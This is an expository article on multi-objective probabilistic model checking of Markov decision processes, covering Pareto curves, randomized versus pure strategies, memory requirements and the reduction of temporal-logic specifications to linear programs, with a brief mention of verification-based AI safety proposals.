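# Multi-objective probabilistic model checking of several safety specifications

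## The problem: one strategy, several specifications

Multi-objective probabilistic model checking is a branch of formal verification, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. It deals with systems that choose actions whose results depend partly on chance. Given a mathematical model of such a system and a list of requirements, it calculates which combinations of probabilities a single strategy for choosing actions can achieve, with one probability for meeting each requirement.

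Requirements often compete. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a server with two clients. The operator wants every request from client 1 to get a response eventually, and wants the same for client 2. A schedule that makes the first more likely may make the second less likely. If we compute the best probability for each client separately, there may be no schedule that achieves both.

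### Models, strategies and runs

The standard model for such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and each state has at least one available action. If the system takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a known probability P(s, a, s′), and these probabilities add up to 1 over all s′. Labels on the states record which basic facts hold there, such as "collision" or "at the depot". If every state has only one action, there is nothing to choose and the MDP is a Markov chain.

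The children's board game First Orchard is a convenient example. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) uses it to teach Storm, a widely used program for probabilistic model checking. The players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven reaches the orchard. A state records how much fruit hangs on each tree, how far away the raven is and what the die shows. The die roll is random, and the players have a real choice only when it shows a basket, because then they may pick any fruit. The full game has around 22,500 states, and the best possible play wins with probability 0.6314.

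A run is a complete history of the system, written as an infinite sequence of states that begins in the starting state and follows possible transitions. The modeller can include systems that stop by having the final state lead only back to itself.

A strategy (also called a policy, scheduler or adversary) is a rule that picks the next action based on the history so far. Formally, it maps each finite history to a probability distribution over the actions available at its end. A pure strategy always puts all the probability on one action, whereas a randomized strategy can spread it over several. A memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. In First Orchard, "take whichever fruit has the most left" is pure and memoryless.

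Fixing a strategy σ resolves every nondeterministic choice and yields a Markov chain whose states are the possible histories. A run of this chain satisfies a specification φ with probability Pr_σ(φ). Model checking a single specification means finding the largest or smallest value of Pr_σ(φ) over all strategies.

### Specifications

A specification is a property that each run either satisfies or violates. Engineers often write specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL formulas combine basic facts, taken from the labels, using "and", "or", "not" and operators about time. F p means that p holds at some step of the run ("finally"), and G p means that p holds at every step ("globally"). X p means that p holds at the next step. The formula p U q means that q holds at some step and p holds at every step until then.

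Many specifications used in practice take one of two simple forms. A safety specification requires that the system never reach a bad state, as in G ¬collision, where ¬ means "not". A reachability specification requires that it eventually reach a goal, as in F depot. A run violates G ¬collision exactly when it satisfies F collision, so the probability of never colliding is 1 minus the probability of reaching a collision, and a method for computing probabilities for one form also works for the other. However, an observer can detect a safety violation after finitely many steps, and nothing later can undo it, while a run that has not yet reached its goal may still do so.

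Other requirements need nested operators. The requirement that the server respond to a client's requests is G (request → F response), which means that whenever there is a request, a response eventually follows. A rover that should keep collecting data forever has the specification G F sample, which allows gaps of any length between samples as long as another sample always follows.

All of these are ω-regular properties, where ω (omega) indicates that they concern infinite sequences. A property is ω-regular if a Büchi automaton can recognise it. A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run in order and accepts the run if some way of reading it passes through designated states infinitely often. Büchi automata can express every property that LTL can, as well as some that it cannot, such as the requirement that p hold at every second step, whatever happens in between.

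### Achievable probabilities and the Pareto curve

With k specifications φ₁, …, φₖ, each strategy σ has k probabilities, and together they form its satisfaction vector:

t(σ) = (Pr_σ(φ₁), …, Pr_σ(φₖ)).

Each entry counts the runs that satisfy one specification, whether or not they satisfy the others. It does not measure how often a run satisfies all of them.

A vector of thresholds r = (r₁, …, rₖ) is achievable if some strategy σ meets or exceeds every threshold, that is, if t(σ) ≥ r. The achievable set contains all such vectors, so it includes every satisfaction vector and everything below it. For example, if some strategy attains (0.9, 0.8), then (0.5, 0.5) is also achievable because the same strategy exceeds both thresholds.

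Most of the set is therefore of little interest, and what matters is its outer edge. One vector dominates another if it is at least as large in every coordinate and larger in at least one. The Pareto curve consists of the achievable vectors that no other achievable vector dominates. At a point on the curve, raising any one probability means lowering another. (With three or more specifications the "curve" is generally a surface, but the name has stuck.)

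Etessami and colleagues illustrate this with a small MDP. The two specifications are to reach a state P₁ and to reach a state P₂, and the controller can take one of three actions from the starting state. The first action reaches P₁ with probability 0.6 and never reaches P₂, so the pure strategy that chooses it has the satisfaction vector (0.6, 0). The other two pure strategies, which choose the second and third actions, have the vectors (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). None dominates another, so which one a user should prefer depends on how much each specification matters.

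### Three queries

*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) distinguishes three questions a user can ask about such a model. The questions differ in how many thresholds the user leaves unspecified.

In an achievability query, the user fixes all the thresholds and asks whether any strategy meets them. Forejt and colleagues use a small MDP with two target states, s₁ and s₃. A strategy exists that reaches s₁ with probability at least 0.2 and s₃ with probability at least 0.7. If the user raises the first threshold to 0.4 and keeps the second, no strategy meets both.

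In a numerical query, the user leaves one threshold open and asks for the best value it can take while the other thresholds are met. In the same MDP, the highest probability of reaching s₁ while still reaching s₃ with probability at least 0.7 is 0.3, which explains both earlier answers. The open quantity can also be an expected value. For example, Volk and colleagues ask for the maximum expected length of a game of First Orchard among policies that win at least 60% of the time.

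In a Pareto query, the user leaves two or more thresholds open and receives the trade-off curve. For the two targets s₁ and s₃, the curve is the line segment between the satisfaction vectors of the MDP's two pure memoryless strategies. The point (0.3, 0.7) from the numerical query lies on this segment.

Users can write this directly in the tools' input language. For example, Storm's documentation gives the achievability query `multi(P>=0.3 [ F "one" ], P>=0.5 [ G "two" ])`, which combines one reachability and one safety specification. Replacing the first bound with `Pmax=?` makes it a numerical query, and replacing both makes it a Pareto query.

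### Some strategy or every strategy

All three queries are about what some strategy can do. They suit synthesis, where the designer controls the choices and wants a controller that meets the thresholds. Verification usually means checking whether every strategy meets them. This is appropriate when the open choices in the model represent things outside the designer's control, such as the behaviour of an external user or the order in which parallel components act.

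The two questions are easy to confuse because their notation is nearly the same. *Multi-objective properties*, a page in the manual of PRISM, another leading model checker, describes both. The single property `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` states that the probability of an error is below 0.01 under all strategies. When bounds of the same form appear inside a `multi(...)` query, PRISM by default checks only whether there is a strategy that meets them all. A "yes" to such a query doesn't guarantee that the bounds will hold if someone else makes the system's choices.

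Computing the maximum for each specification separately answers neither question. In the three-action example the maxima are 0.6 and 0.8. They rule out some demands, such as reaching P₁ with probability 0.7. But the maxima come from different actions, so two thresholds may be impossible to meet together even when both are below 0.6. For example, no strategy meets thresholds of 0.55 and 0.55, which add up to 1.1. The two probabilities add up to 0.6 under the first action, 0.8 under the second and 1.0 under the third, and choosing randomly among the actions cannot raise the sum above 1.0.

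Verification depends on the minimum probabilities, not the maxima, because every strategy must meet the lower bound. Here both minima are 0, since the first action never reaches P₂ and the second never reaches P₁. No positive threshold therefore holds for every strategy, although some strategy achieves (0.5, 0.5).

If the demand is only a list of lower bounds, however, verification splits into separate problems, because every strategy meets all the bounds exactly when each specification's minimum probability meets its bound. A joint analysis is necessary when the demand links the specifications. Etessami and colleagues consider statements about one component of a larger system, of the form "if the inputs satisfy φ₁ with probability at least r₁, then the outputs satisfy φ₂ with probability at least r₂". Such a statement holds for every strategy exactly when no strategy satisfies φ₁ with probability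 at least r₁ and φ₂ with probability below r₂, so we can check it by asking whether such a strategy exists. They show that any combination of probability bounds with "and", "or" and "not" similarly reduces to achievability queries, some with strict inequalities, though the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the combination.

### History and use in AI safety

Early work dealt with a single specification. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1995), in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, counted a concurrent probabilistic program as correct if it satisfies its LTL formula with probability 1 under every scheduler. Their algorithm takes time quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the size of the formula, and they proved that the double exponential is unavoidable in the worst case. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995), in *Model checking of probabilistic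 and nondeterministic systems*, gave algorithms for another family of temporal logics that run in time polynomial in the size of the system. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis (1998), in *Markov decision processes and regular events*, then let the reward for a run depend on which of several ω-regular properties it satisfies. Their method can maximise a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, but they did not study the trade-offs between them. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006) studied trade-offs in MDPs with several discounted rewards, where later gains count for less. Temporal specifications have no discounting, since a robot that reaches the depot late has still reached it, and without discounting some quantities that would always be finite can become infinite. Etessami, Yannakakis and colleagues solved this problem in a 2007 conference paper and its 2008 journal version. Their algorithm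 runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. It decides whether a vector of thresholds is achievable and, if so, produces a strategy that achieves it.

In AI safety, the question comes up in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that AI systems carry quantitative guarantees because testing alone can miss serious failures. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not. An MDP is a simple world model in this sense, and a model checker is a verifier. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses "safety" broadly, for the most important requirements of any kind,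 and suggests that several specifications may be desirable because an adequate one is so hard to formulate. One form it suggests is a set of linear inequalities on reachability probabilities that must all hold, of which a list of thresholds is the simplest case. Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), grew out of similar ideas. Its original plan (Dalrymple, *Safeguarded AI*, 2024) included deliberation among stakeholders about acceptable risks, and bargaining methods to help train systems against several objectives. The programme has since cut its machine-learning part and turned first to cybersecurity. The revised plan (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026) still has specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, and still lists bargaining among stakeholders as an open problem.

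### A robot with three routes

A small example shows most of what happens when specifications compete. A delivery robot has two specifications: never collide with anything (G ¬collision) and eventually reach the depot (F depot). The robot first takes one of three routes, A, B or C, and chance determines the rest. The corresponding MDP has a starting state with three actions, each leading to one of four outcomes. Each outcome corresponds to a satisfaction pattern, which is the subset of the specifications that a run satisfies. The numbers do not describe a real robot.

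| Route | Both satisfied | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Satisfaction vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | (0.95, 0.75) |
| B | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 | (0.75, 0.95) |
| C | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | (0.84, 0.84) |

The values in the last column are sums of values in the other columns. On route A, the robot avoids collisions with probability 0.70 + 0.25 = 0.95 and reaches the depot with probability 0.70 + 0.05 = 0.75. On route B, these two probabilities are swapped. On route C, a collision is the only thing that can go wrong, and it also ends the delivery, so both probabilities are 0.84.

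## Why randomized strategies make the achievable set convex

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot requires a probability of at least 0.845 for each of the two specifications. No single route meets both requirements. Route A reaches the depot with probability only 0.75, route B avoids collisions with probability only 0.75, and route C satisfies each specification with probability 0.84. But if the robot tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, both probabilities are 0.85.

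This works because the achievable set is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. It is convex for every MDP and every list of specifications, provided that strategies can be randomized and can depend on what has happened so far.

### One coin toss at the start

Take any two strategies σ₁ and σ₂ and a number λ between 0 and 1. Before the first step, toss a coin that lands heads with probability λ, independently of every chance event in the model. After heads, follow σ₁ for the rest of the run, and after tails, follow σ₂. Call the combined strategy σ. A run that satisfies φ does so either after heads or after tails, so

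Pr_σ(φ) = λ · Pr_σ₁(φ) + (1 − λ) · Pr_σ₂(φ).

This formula holds whatever φ is. It could be a safety specification, an LTL formula or anything else that has a probability. The same coin also decides for all k specifications at once, so λ is the same in every coordinate, and the satisfaction vector as a whole is a weighted average:

t(σ) = λ · t(σ₁) + (1 − λ) · t(σ₂).

Now let r and s be two achievable vectors of thresholds. By definition, there are strategies σ₁ and σ₂ with t(σ₁) ≥ r and t(σ₂) ≥ s. Multiplying the first inequality by λ and the second by 1 − λ and adding them gives t(σ) ≥ λr + (1 − λ)s, so the point λr + (1 − λ)s is also achievable. As λ goes from 0 to 1, this point covers the whole segment from s to r, so the achievable set is convex.

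For the robot, let p be the probability of choosing route A, with route B as the alternative. The satisfaction vector is

(0.95p + 0.75(1 − p), 0.75p + 0.95(1 − p)) = (0.75 + 0.2p, 0.95 − 0.2p).

The first entry is at least 0.845 when p is at least 0.475, and the second is at least 0.845 when p is at most 0.525. Any p from 0.475 to 0.525 meets both thresholds, and p = 0.5 gives (0.85, 0.85).

Some mixtures of A and B dominate route C, although neither A nor B does so alone, so C is a sensible compromise only among the three pure routes. The half-and-half mixture is better than C in both coordinates, and every mixture with p between 0.45 and 0.55 dominates it. The Pareto curve is the segment from (0.95, 0.75) to (0.75, 0.95). The two probabilities add up to 1.70 everywhere on this segment and to 1.68 for route C, so C lies just below the curve.

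With only one specification, randomizing between two strategies would gain nothing. The mixture's probability of satisfying the specification would lie between those of the two strategies, so the better one would do at least as well alone. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) attributes the difference to how we compare results. Two numbers can always be ranked, but two vectors may be incomparable, and then their average can be a vector that no pure strategy attains.

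### Randomizing at every step

An initial coin toss does not quite fit the definition of a strategy, because the probabilities of the next actions may depend only on the history, and the result of the toss is not part of it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a construction that gets rid of the coin. Let q₁(h) be the product of the probabilities with which σ₁ would have chosen the actions in the history h, and define q₂(h) in the same way for σ₂. An observer who saw h, but not the coin, would conclude that it had landed heads with probability

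w(h) = λq₁(h) / (λq₁(h) + (1 − λ)q₂(h)).

Bayes' rule gives the weight w(h). After history h, the new strategy chooses each action a with probability w(h) · σ₁(h)(a) + (1 − w(h)) · σ₂(h)(a). If neither strategy could have produced h, it can choose any action. Induction on the length of the history shows that the new strategy produces the same distribution over runs as the coin toss.

For example, suppose that at every step σ₁ goes left with probability 0.9 and σ₂ goes left with probability 0.3, and that the coin is fair. The new strategy goes left at the first step with probability 0.6. If it does, w rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it goes left at the second step with probability 0.75 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 0.3 = 0.75. The probability of two lefts in a row is 0.6 · 0.75 = 0.45. The coin toss gives the same probability, 0.5 · 0.81 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.45. A strategy without memory that went left with probability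 0.6 at every step would give only 0.36, so the new strategy's choices must depend on its past moves to match the coin toss.

The MDP's transition probabilities are the same under both strategies, so they cancel out of the formula for w(h). The construction therefore also works if we are unsure which of several sets of transition probabilities is correct. Grand-Clément uses it to show that the possible vectors of expected rewards still form a convex set when each objective has its own transition probabilities, although the vectors of memoryless strategies alone may not form one in that setting.

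Step-by-step randomization can therefore achieve everything that an initial toss can, but no more, even though it can toss a fresh coin at every step and choose the odds based on what has happened. To see why, suppose we draw an infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1 before the run begins, and the strategy uses the nth number for its nth random choice. Once the list is fixed, each history leads to one particular action, so the strategy is pure. Drawing the list therefore amounts to choosing a pure strategy at random at the start. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) builds on this idea to show that the expected payoff of any randomized strategy is an average of the expected payoffs of pure ones, as long as those expectations are finite. This covers the probability of satisfying a specification, which is the expected payoff when a run earns 1 for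 satisfying the specification and 0 otherwise.

Kuhn's theorem states that the two ways of randomizing are equivalent. However, the initial mixture may need uncountably many pure strategies to reproduce the whole distribution over runs. For example, if a strategy tosses a fair coin at every step forever, each infinite sequence of heads and tails gives a different pure strategy, and infinitely many of these need unlimited memory to follow their sequence. A few pure strategies are enough if we only want to reproduce k satisfaction probabilities.

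### Vertices, and how many strategies to mix

For ω-regular specifications, the possible satisfaction vectors form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many vertices. Pure strategies attain every vertex. For any vertex v, we can choose weights w₁, …, wₖ so that the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ is larger at v than at any other point of the polytope. Some strategy attains v, and v is then an average of the satisfaction vectors of pure strategies. None of these vectors has a larger weighted sum than v. If a positive fraction of them had a smaller one, the average would be smaller too, so almost all of them must have the same weighted sum as v. Only v has that sum, so some pure strategy attains v. Main and Randour prove the corresponding result for all payoffs whose expectations are finite under every strategy, including cases where the set is convex but not a polytope.

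In the robot example, the achievable set is a pentagon with vertices (0, 0), (0.95, 0), (0.95, 0.75), (0.75, 0.95) and (0, 0.95). The vertices on the axes exist only because the set includes everything below an achievable vector. The other two are the ends of the Pareto curve, and the pure strategies A and B achieve them. Although some pure strategy achieves each vertex, many others, such as Route C, give vectors that are not vertices and often lie inside the set.

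Carathéodory's theorem states that in k dimensions, any average of points in a set is also an average of at most k + 1 of them. Main and Randour conclude that, for k specifications, mixing k + 1 pure strategies is enough to match any satisfaction vector exactly. Meeting k thresholds takes at most k pure strategies, so two are enough for two specifications. This is because achievable thresholds lie on or below some point of the Pareto curve, and each point of the curve lies on a face with at most k − 1 dimensions, where the theorem gives a bound of (k − 1) + 1 = k.

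These strategies may also be nearly identical. For MDPs with several discounted rewards, in which every state has some chance of being the initial state, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves that the pure strategies at neighbouring vertices almost always differ in their action at just one state. A designer can then move along an edge of the Pareto curve by randomizing only at that state. For long-run average costs, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds that a point inside a higher-dimensional face may require randomizing in as many states as there are objectives. In a model with thousands of states, the great majority of decisions therefore usually remain deterministic.

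### When the strategy also needs memory

The robot makes its only decision at the first step, so it has nothing to remember. In general, a strategy may need both randomization and memory, even when each specification only has to hold with probability above zero. Etessami and colleagues show this with a two-state MDP. In the state labelled P₁, the controller can stay (action a) or move permanently to the state labelled P₂ (action b). The two specifications are G F P₁ and G F P₂, which require the run to visit P₁ and P₂, respectively, infinitely often.

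No run satisfies both specifications, because a run that reaches P₂ never returns to P₁. A pure strategy, with or without memory, cannot give both specifications positive probability, because nothing in this model is random and the strategy produces a single run. A memoryless randomized strategy cannot do so either. If the controller chooses b with a fixed positive probability, however small, every time it is in P₁, then with probability 1 it eventually chooses b, and G F P₁ has probability 0. If it never chooses b, G F P₂ has probability 0.

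A strategy that uses both randomization and memory succeeds. At the first visit to P₁ it tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b, and from the second visit onwards it always chooses a. Each specification is then satisfied with probability 0.5. The strategy needs one bit of memory to record whether it has already tossed the coin. The two pure strategies it mixes ("always stay" and "leave at once") are memoryless, so the controller needs memory only to stick to the result of the toss.

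Strategies need no memory if every specification is to reach some target and every target state is absorbing, so that a run that enters it stays there. Etessami and colleagues prove by contradiction that randomized memoryless strategies then achieve every vector that arbitrary strategies can. Let U be the set of vectors that these memoryless strategies achieve, which is convex by a linear-programming argument. Suppose that some other strategy achieves a vector r outside U. Then a flat surface separates r from U, so some non-negative weights give r a strictly greater weighted sum than any point of U. But maximising a weighted sum of reachability probabilities is a single-reward problem, in which a run receives the weights of the targets it reaches when it arrives. Such problems always have an optimal strategy that is pure and memoryless. No strategy can therefore have a larger weighted sum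 than the best point in U, which contradicts the assumption about r. The same argument shows that the vertices of the Pareto curve have strategies that are memoryless as well as pure.

If a run can pass through one target on its way to another, the strategy may have to remember which targets it has already visited. With k targets, there are 2ᵏ possible sets of visited targets. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019) note in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that memory exponential in the number of objectives is necessary and sufficient in general, provided that the strategy may also randomize.

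Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who wants a high probability of reaching work within 40 minutes and a low average travel time. The bicycle is dependable, while a strike is likely to delay the train. The commuter can keep trying the train, or give up after a certain number of attempts and cycle. No pure strategy achieves both a probability above 0.9 of arriving on time and an average travel time below 27 minutes. A random choice between "always take the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" achieves both, and the second strategy needs memory to count the attempts.

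### Pure strategies only

Without randomization, the achievable set is generally no longer convex, and both the shape of the Pareto curve and the difficulty of computing it change. Delgrange and colleagues study the strictest case, in which strategies must be pure and memoryless. In one of their examples, a small MDP with two sets of target states, these strategies yield only three points on the Pareto curve: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7). The achievable region below these points is shaped like a staircase. For example, none of the three points meets the thresholds (0.5, 0.75).

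With memory, a pure strategy in the same MDP can achieve (1, 0.8). It takes one action on its first visit to a certain state and a different action on later visits, so it reaches the first target with certainty and the second with probability 0.8. If we also allow randomization, we can toss a coin at the start to choose between this strategy and the one for (0, 1). A fair coin gives (0.5, 0.9), and changing the coin's bias gives every other point on the segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0.8). One of these points is (0.7, 0.86), which improves on the earlier compromise of (0.7, 0.7).

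Gaps in the curve make it harder to decide whether given thresholds are achievable. With general strategies, the decision takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP if the number of specifications is fixed. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete with pure memoryless strategies, even for two reachability specifications.

The proof turns a well-known hard problem, subset sum, into an MDP. Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list a₁, …, aₙ add up to exactly a target z. The MDP starts by moving at random to one of n states, choosing state i with probability aᵢ/N, where N is the sum of the whole list. There the controller chooses "yes", which leads to goal g₁, or "no", which leads to goal g₂. A pure strategy is therefore a choice of which numbers to include, and it reaches g₁ with probability equal to the sum of the included numbers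 divided by N. The threshold is z/N for g₁ and 1 − z/N for g₂. Since every run ends in one of the two goals, their probabilities add up to 1, so a strategy can meet both thresholds only by hitting them exactly, which happens if and only if the included numbers add up to z.

For the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 9, which add up to 25, and the target 10, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. No subset adds up to 10 (the nearest sums are 9 and 11), so no pure strategy meets both thresholds. More memory wouldn't help, because there is only one way to reach each state and so nothing to remember. Randomization makes the problem trivial, because the controller can say "yes" with probability 0.4 in every state and so reach g₁ with probability 0.4. The problem was hard only because pure strategies can't achieve the probabilities that lie between those given by the subset sums, and randomized strategies can.

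Trying every pure memoryless strategy is out of the question, since their number often exceeded 10^10,000 in the models that Delgrange and colleagues tested. They instead translate the question into a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. There are highly optimised solvers for such programs, even though the general problem is NP-complete too. For reachability specifications the translation works roughly as follows. For each state s and action a there is a variable b(s, a), which is 1 if the strategy chooses a in s and 0 otherwise, and for each state these variables must add up to 1. For each specification there are also variables x(s), which stand for the probability of reaching the target from s, and x(s, a), which stand for the same probability if the strategy chooses a. They must satisfy

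x(s, a) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), x(s, a) ≤ b(s, a), and x(s) ≤ Σ x(s, a),

where the first sum runs over the next states s′ and the last over the actions a. The value of x is 1 at the target and 0 wherever the target is out of reach. The second inequality switches off every action that the strategy does not choose. Finally, x at the starting state must be at least the threshold. If the solver finds values for all the variables, it has found a strategy.

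If the strategy chooses an action in s that leads straight back to s, the inequalities only require that x(s) be no larger than itself, so the solver could set x(s) to 1 even though the run never reaches the target. The same can happen in any end component, a part of the MDP in which a strategy can stay forever while visiting all of its states. Most of the effort in the translation is in adding variables and inequalities that detect when the chosen strategy gets stuck like this and set the probability of reaching the target to 0.

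Drawing the whole curve takes many such programs. If the set is convex, every point on the line segment between two achievable points is also achievable. With pure strategies, the points in between may not be achievable, so the solver has to search every gap. A search that only maximises weighted sums also misses some points on the pure curve. It misses Route C, for example, because A or B has a larger weighted sum whatever positive weights we choose. Delgrange and colleagues therefore restrict the search to one region of the plane at a time. When the solver finds a point that maximises the weighted sum in that region, everything below the point is achievable, and nothing in the region with a larger weighted sum is. They then search the remaining pieces in the same way, until what is left is smaller than the precision the user asked for.

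The method was implemented in Storm with the commercial solver Gurobi and tested on 13 benchmarks from scheduling, planning and communication protocols, with a limit of two hours per run. At a precision of 1% of each objective's range, Storm finished the first, smaller version of 12 of the 13 benchmarks. A model of an unmanned aircraft with around 200,000 states took 400 seconds and gave 39 points. At a precision of 0.1%, Storm finished 10 of the 13. Twelve of the benchmarks also had larger versions, of which Storm finished 10 at 1% precision but only 2 at 0.1%.

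Size alone does not explain which models were hard. A scheduling problem with three objectives and just 117 states took 34 minutes at the coarser precision, five times as long as the aircraft model. The one benchmark that failed at every setting, a mutual-exclusion protocol, also had three objectives. Even there, the user can stop the search at any time and keep the points found so far, which numbered 65 after two hours. The results show that restricting the search to strategies that don't randomize is feasible for many models of practical size, but the computation needed rises steeply with the precision and the number of specifications.

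### Memory in place of coins

A pure strategy can sometimes use the randomness of the system it controls instead of randomizing its own choices. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP in which the controller can wait or take action α, which leads to the first target. Each time it waits, the system moves to the second target with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose we want to reach the two targets with probabilities (0.125, 0.875). A randomized strategy can take α at the start with probability 0.125 and otherwise keep waiting. A pure strategy can count its waits and take α after the third if the system still hasn't moved. This happens with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so both strategies achieve the same vector.

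A pure strategy can attain (0.5ᵏ, 1 − 0.5ᵏ) by counting with k memory states, and Delgrange and colleagues note that fewer are not enough. A randomized strategy needs only one coin with the right odds, whatever k is. The memory a pure strategy needs therefore depends on the target point as well as the number of specifications, and no upper limit works for all points.

To search for pure strategies with a fixed amount of memory, Delgrange and colleagues attach K memory states to the MDP and let the controller choose the next memory state along with the next action. A pure memoryless strategy in this larger MDP is a pure strategy with K memory states in the original one, so the same program works. On a benchmark in which a server polls several stations, two memory states with a single switch from one to the other gave a noticeably better Pareto curve than memoryless strategies. They also did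 better than memory that records which targets the run has visited, although that would be the best kind of memory if the strategy could also randomize. This may be because a pure strategy needs memory both to track progress and to imitate random choices, and a record of visited targets helps mainly with tracking progress.

A strategy can borrow randomness from the model only if something random happens before the decision. Nothing random happens in the two-state example with P₁ and P₂, so pure strategies attain only (1, 0) and (0, 1), even with unlimited memory. The robot has the same problem because it chooses its route before any random event occurs. If it could first observe something unpredictable and irrelevant to the delivery, such as whether the last digit of a sensor reading is odd, it could use that instead of a coin. But adding such an observation to the model amounts to adding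 a random number generator.

Randomization also cannot always replace memory. Main and Randour construct an MDP with two numerical payoffs in which a strategy has to go round a loop a certain number of times before leaving, and each number of rounds gives a different vertex of the payoff set. Since a vertex is not an average of other points in the set, a strategy that randomizes between different numbers of rounds cannot achieve one. The strategy has to count the rounds, and no fixed amount of memory is enough for all the vertices.

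### Objections to randomizing

Delgrange and colleagues give practical reasons for avoiding randomized strategies. Randomization makes behaviour harder to reproduce, which complicates debugging. If a robot drives into a shelf, an engineer who restarts it in the same situation may see it do something else. Randomized strategies are also unpopular in medicine, and in product design every unit is supposed to have the same design. Grand-Clément adds that a randomized strategy leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and asks how one would explain this to health practitioners.

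The results above address some of this. One toss at the start is as good as any other kind of randomization, so a designer can randomize only then and log the result. The system then follows a pure strategy that an engineer can replay, except for chance events in the environment, which would occur anyway. With two specifications, there are at most two such strategies to test and debug. In medicine, an initial toss would at least let each patient follow one consistent treatment plan instead of being randomized again at every visit. It would not remove the objection that two patients in the same condition may receive different treatment for no medical reason.

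In product design, the answer depends on when the toss happens. A manufacturer who tosses once for each unit sells two designs, while one who tosses once for the entire product line sells only one. In the second case, each unit still has the satisfaction vector (0.85, 0.85) before the toss, but all the units share the result, so the whole line is weak on the same specification.

One objection to this guarantee is that the mixture meets both thresholds before the coin toss but always violates one of them once the result is known. If the robot gets route A, its probability of reaching the depot is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.845. If it gets route B, its probability of avoiding collisions is 0.75, which is also too low. A customer waiting for a parcel, or a pedestrian on route B, might reasonably say that the probability that matters to them is the one for the chosen route, not the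 average of 0.85.

A defender of the mixture can reply that probabilities change during any run. On route C, too, the robot may enter a crowded corridor where the chance of a collision is much higher than 0.16, but that doesn't make the original figure wrong. A threshold of 0.845 on Pr_σ(φ) applies to the probability at the start of the run, and the mixture satisfies it. Over many deliveries with independent tosses, the robot would avoid collisions in about 85% of them and reach the depot in about 85%, compared with 84% for each on route C. An operator who dislikes the coin could get the same averages by alternating between A and B, which is reproducible.

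The reply is convincing if the operator cares about long-run frequencies, but weaker if each delivery has to be defensible by itself. The corridor is part of the robot's environment, but the designer chose to add the coin and could have sent the robot down route C instead. If the thresholds must also hold after the toss, every pure strategy in the mixture has to meet them separately, so any one of those strategies would suffice without the coin. Route C meets the highest threshold that any single route can meet for both specifications, which is 0.84.

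The choice therefore depends partly on the decision rule, since only some rules call for randomization, and partly on how much randomization improves the result. For the robot, it raises the common threshold from 0.84 to 0.85, and many operators would give up that one percentage point for a controller they can explain. In the two-state example, randomization achieves a probability of 0.5 for both specifications, while without it one of them has probability 0. A designer can measure the improvement by comparing the Pareto curves computed with and without randomization.

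## Turning temporal-logic specifications into a linear program

When strategies may randomize, solving a linear program decides whether a list of thresholds is achievable. A linear program is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, usually with a linear expression to maximize. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, but no known algorithm does this for the mixed-integer programs used for pure strategies.

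A linear program can't contain a formula such as G (request → F response), so we must first turn every specification into a requirement to reach certain absorbing states. Etessami and colleagues devised a method for this, and the steps below follow a more recent version from *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* by Baier, Chau and colleagues (2025).

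### Automata that track the specifications

A formula describes a whole run, but a strategy must choose each action after a finite history. We therefore add to each state of the model the state of a deterministic automaton, which summarizes everything in the history that matters for the formula. For G (request → F response), the automaton needs two states, "pending" and "nothing pending". A request without an immediate response moves it to "pending", and a response moves it back. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in "nothing pending" infinitely often.

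In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the next label determine the next state. A nondeterministic Büchi automaton may read the same run in several ways, which is a problem in an MDP because the right way may depend on the future. For example, a Büchi automaton for F G p ("from some step on, p always holds") must choose nondeterministically when that step has come, and no deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property.

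Rabin automata solve the problem with a richer acceptance condition, a set of pairs (K, L) of sets of automaton states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits K infinitely often and L only finitely often. For F G p, two states are enough, "good" if p held at the last step and "bad" if it did not, with the single pair ({good}, {bad}). Every ω-regular property has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

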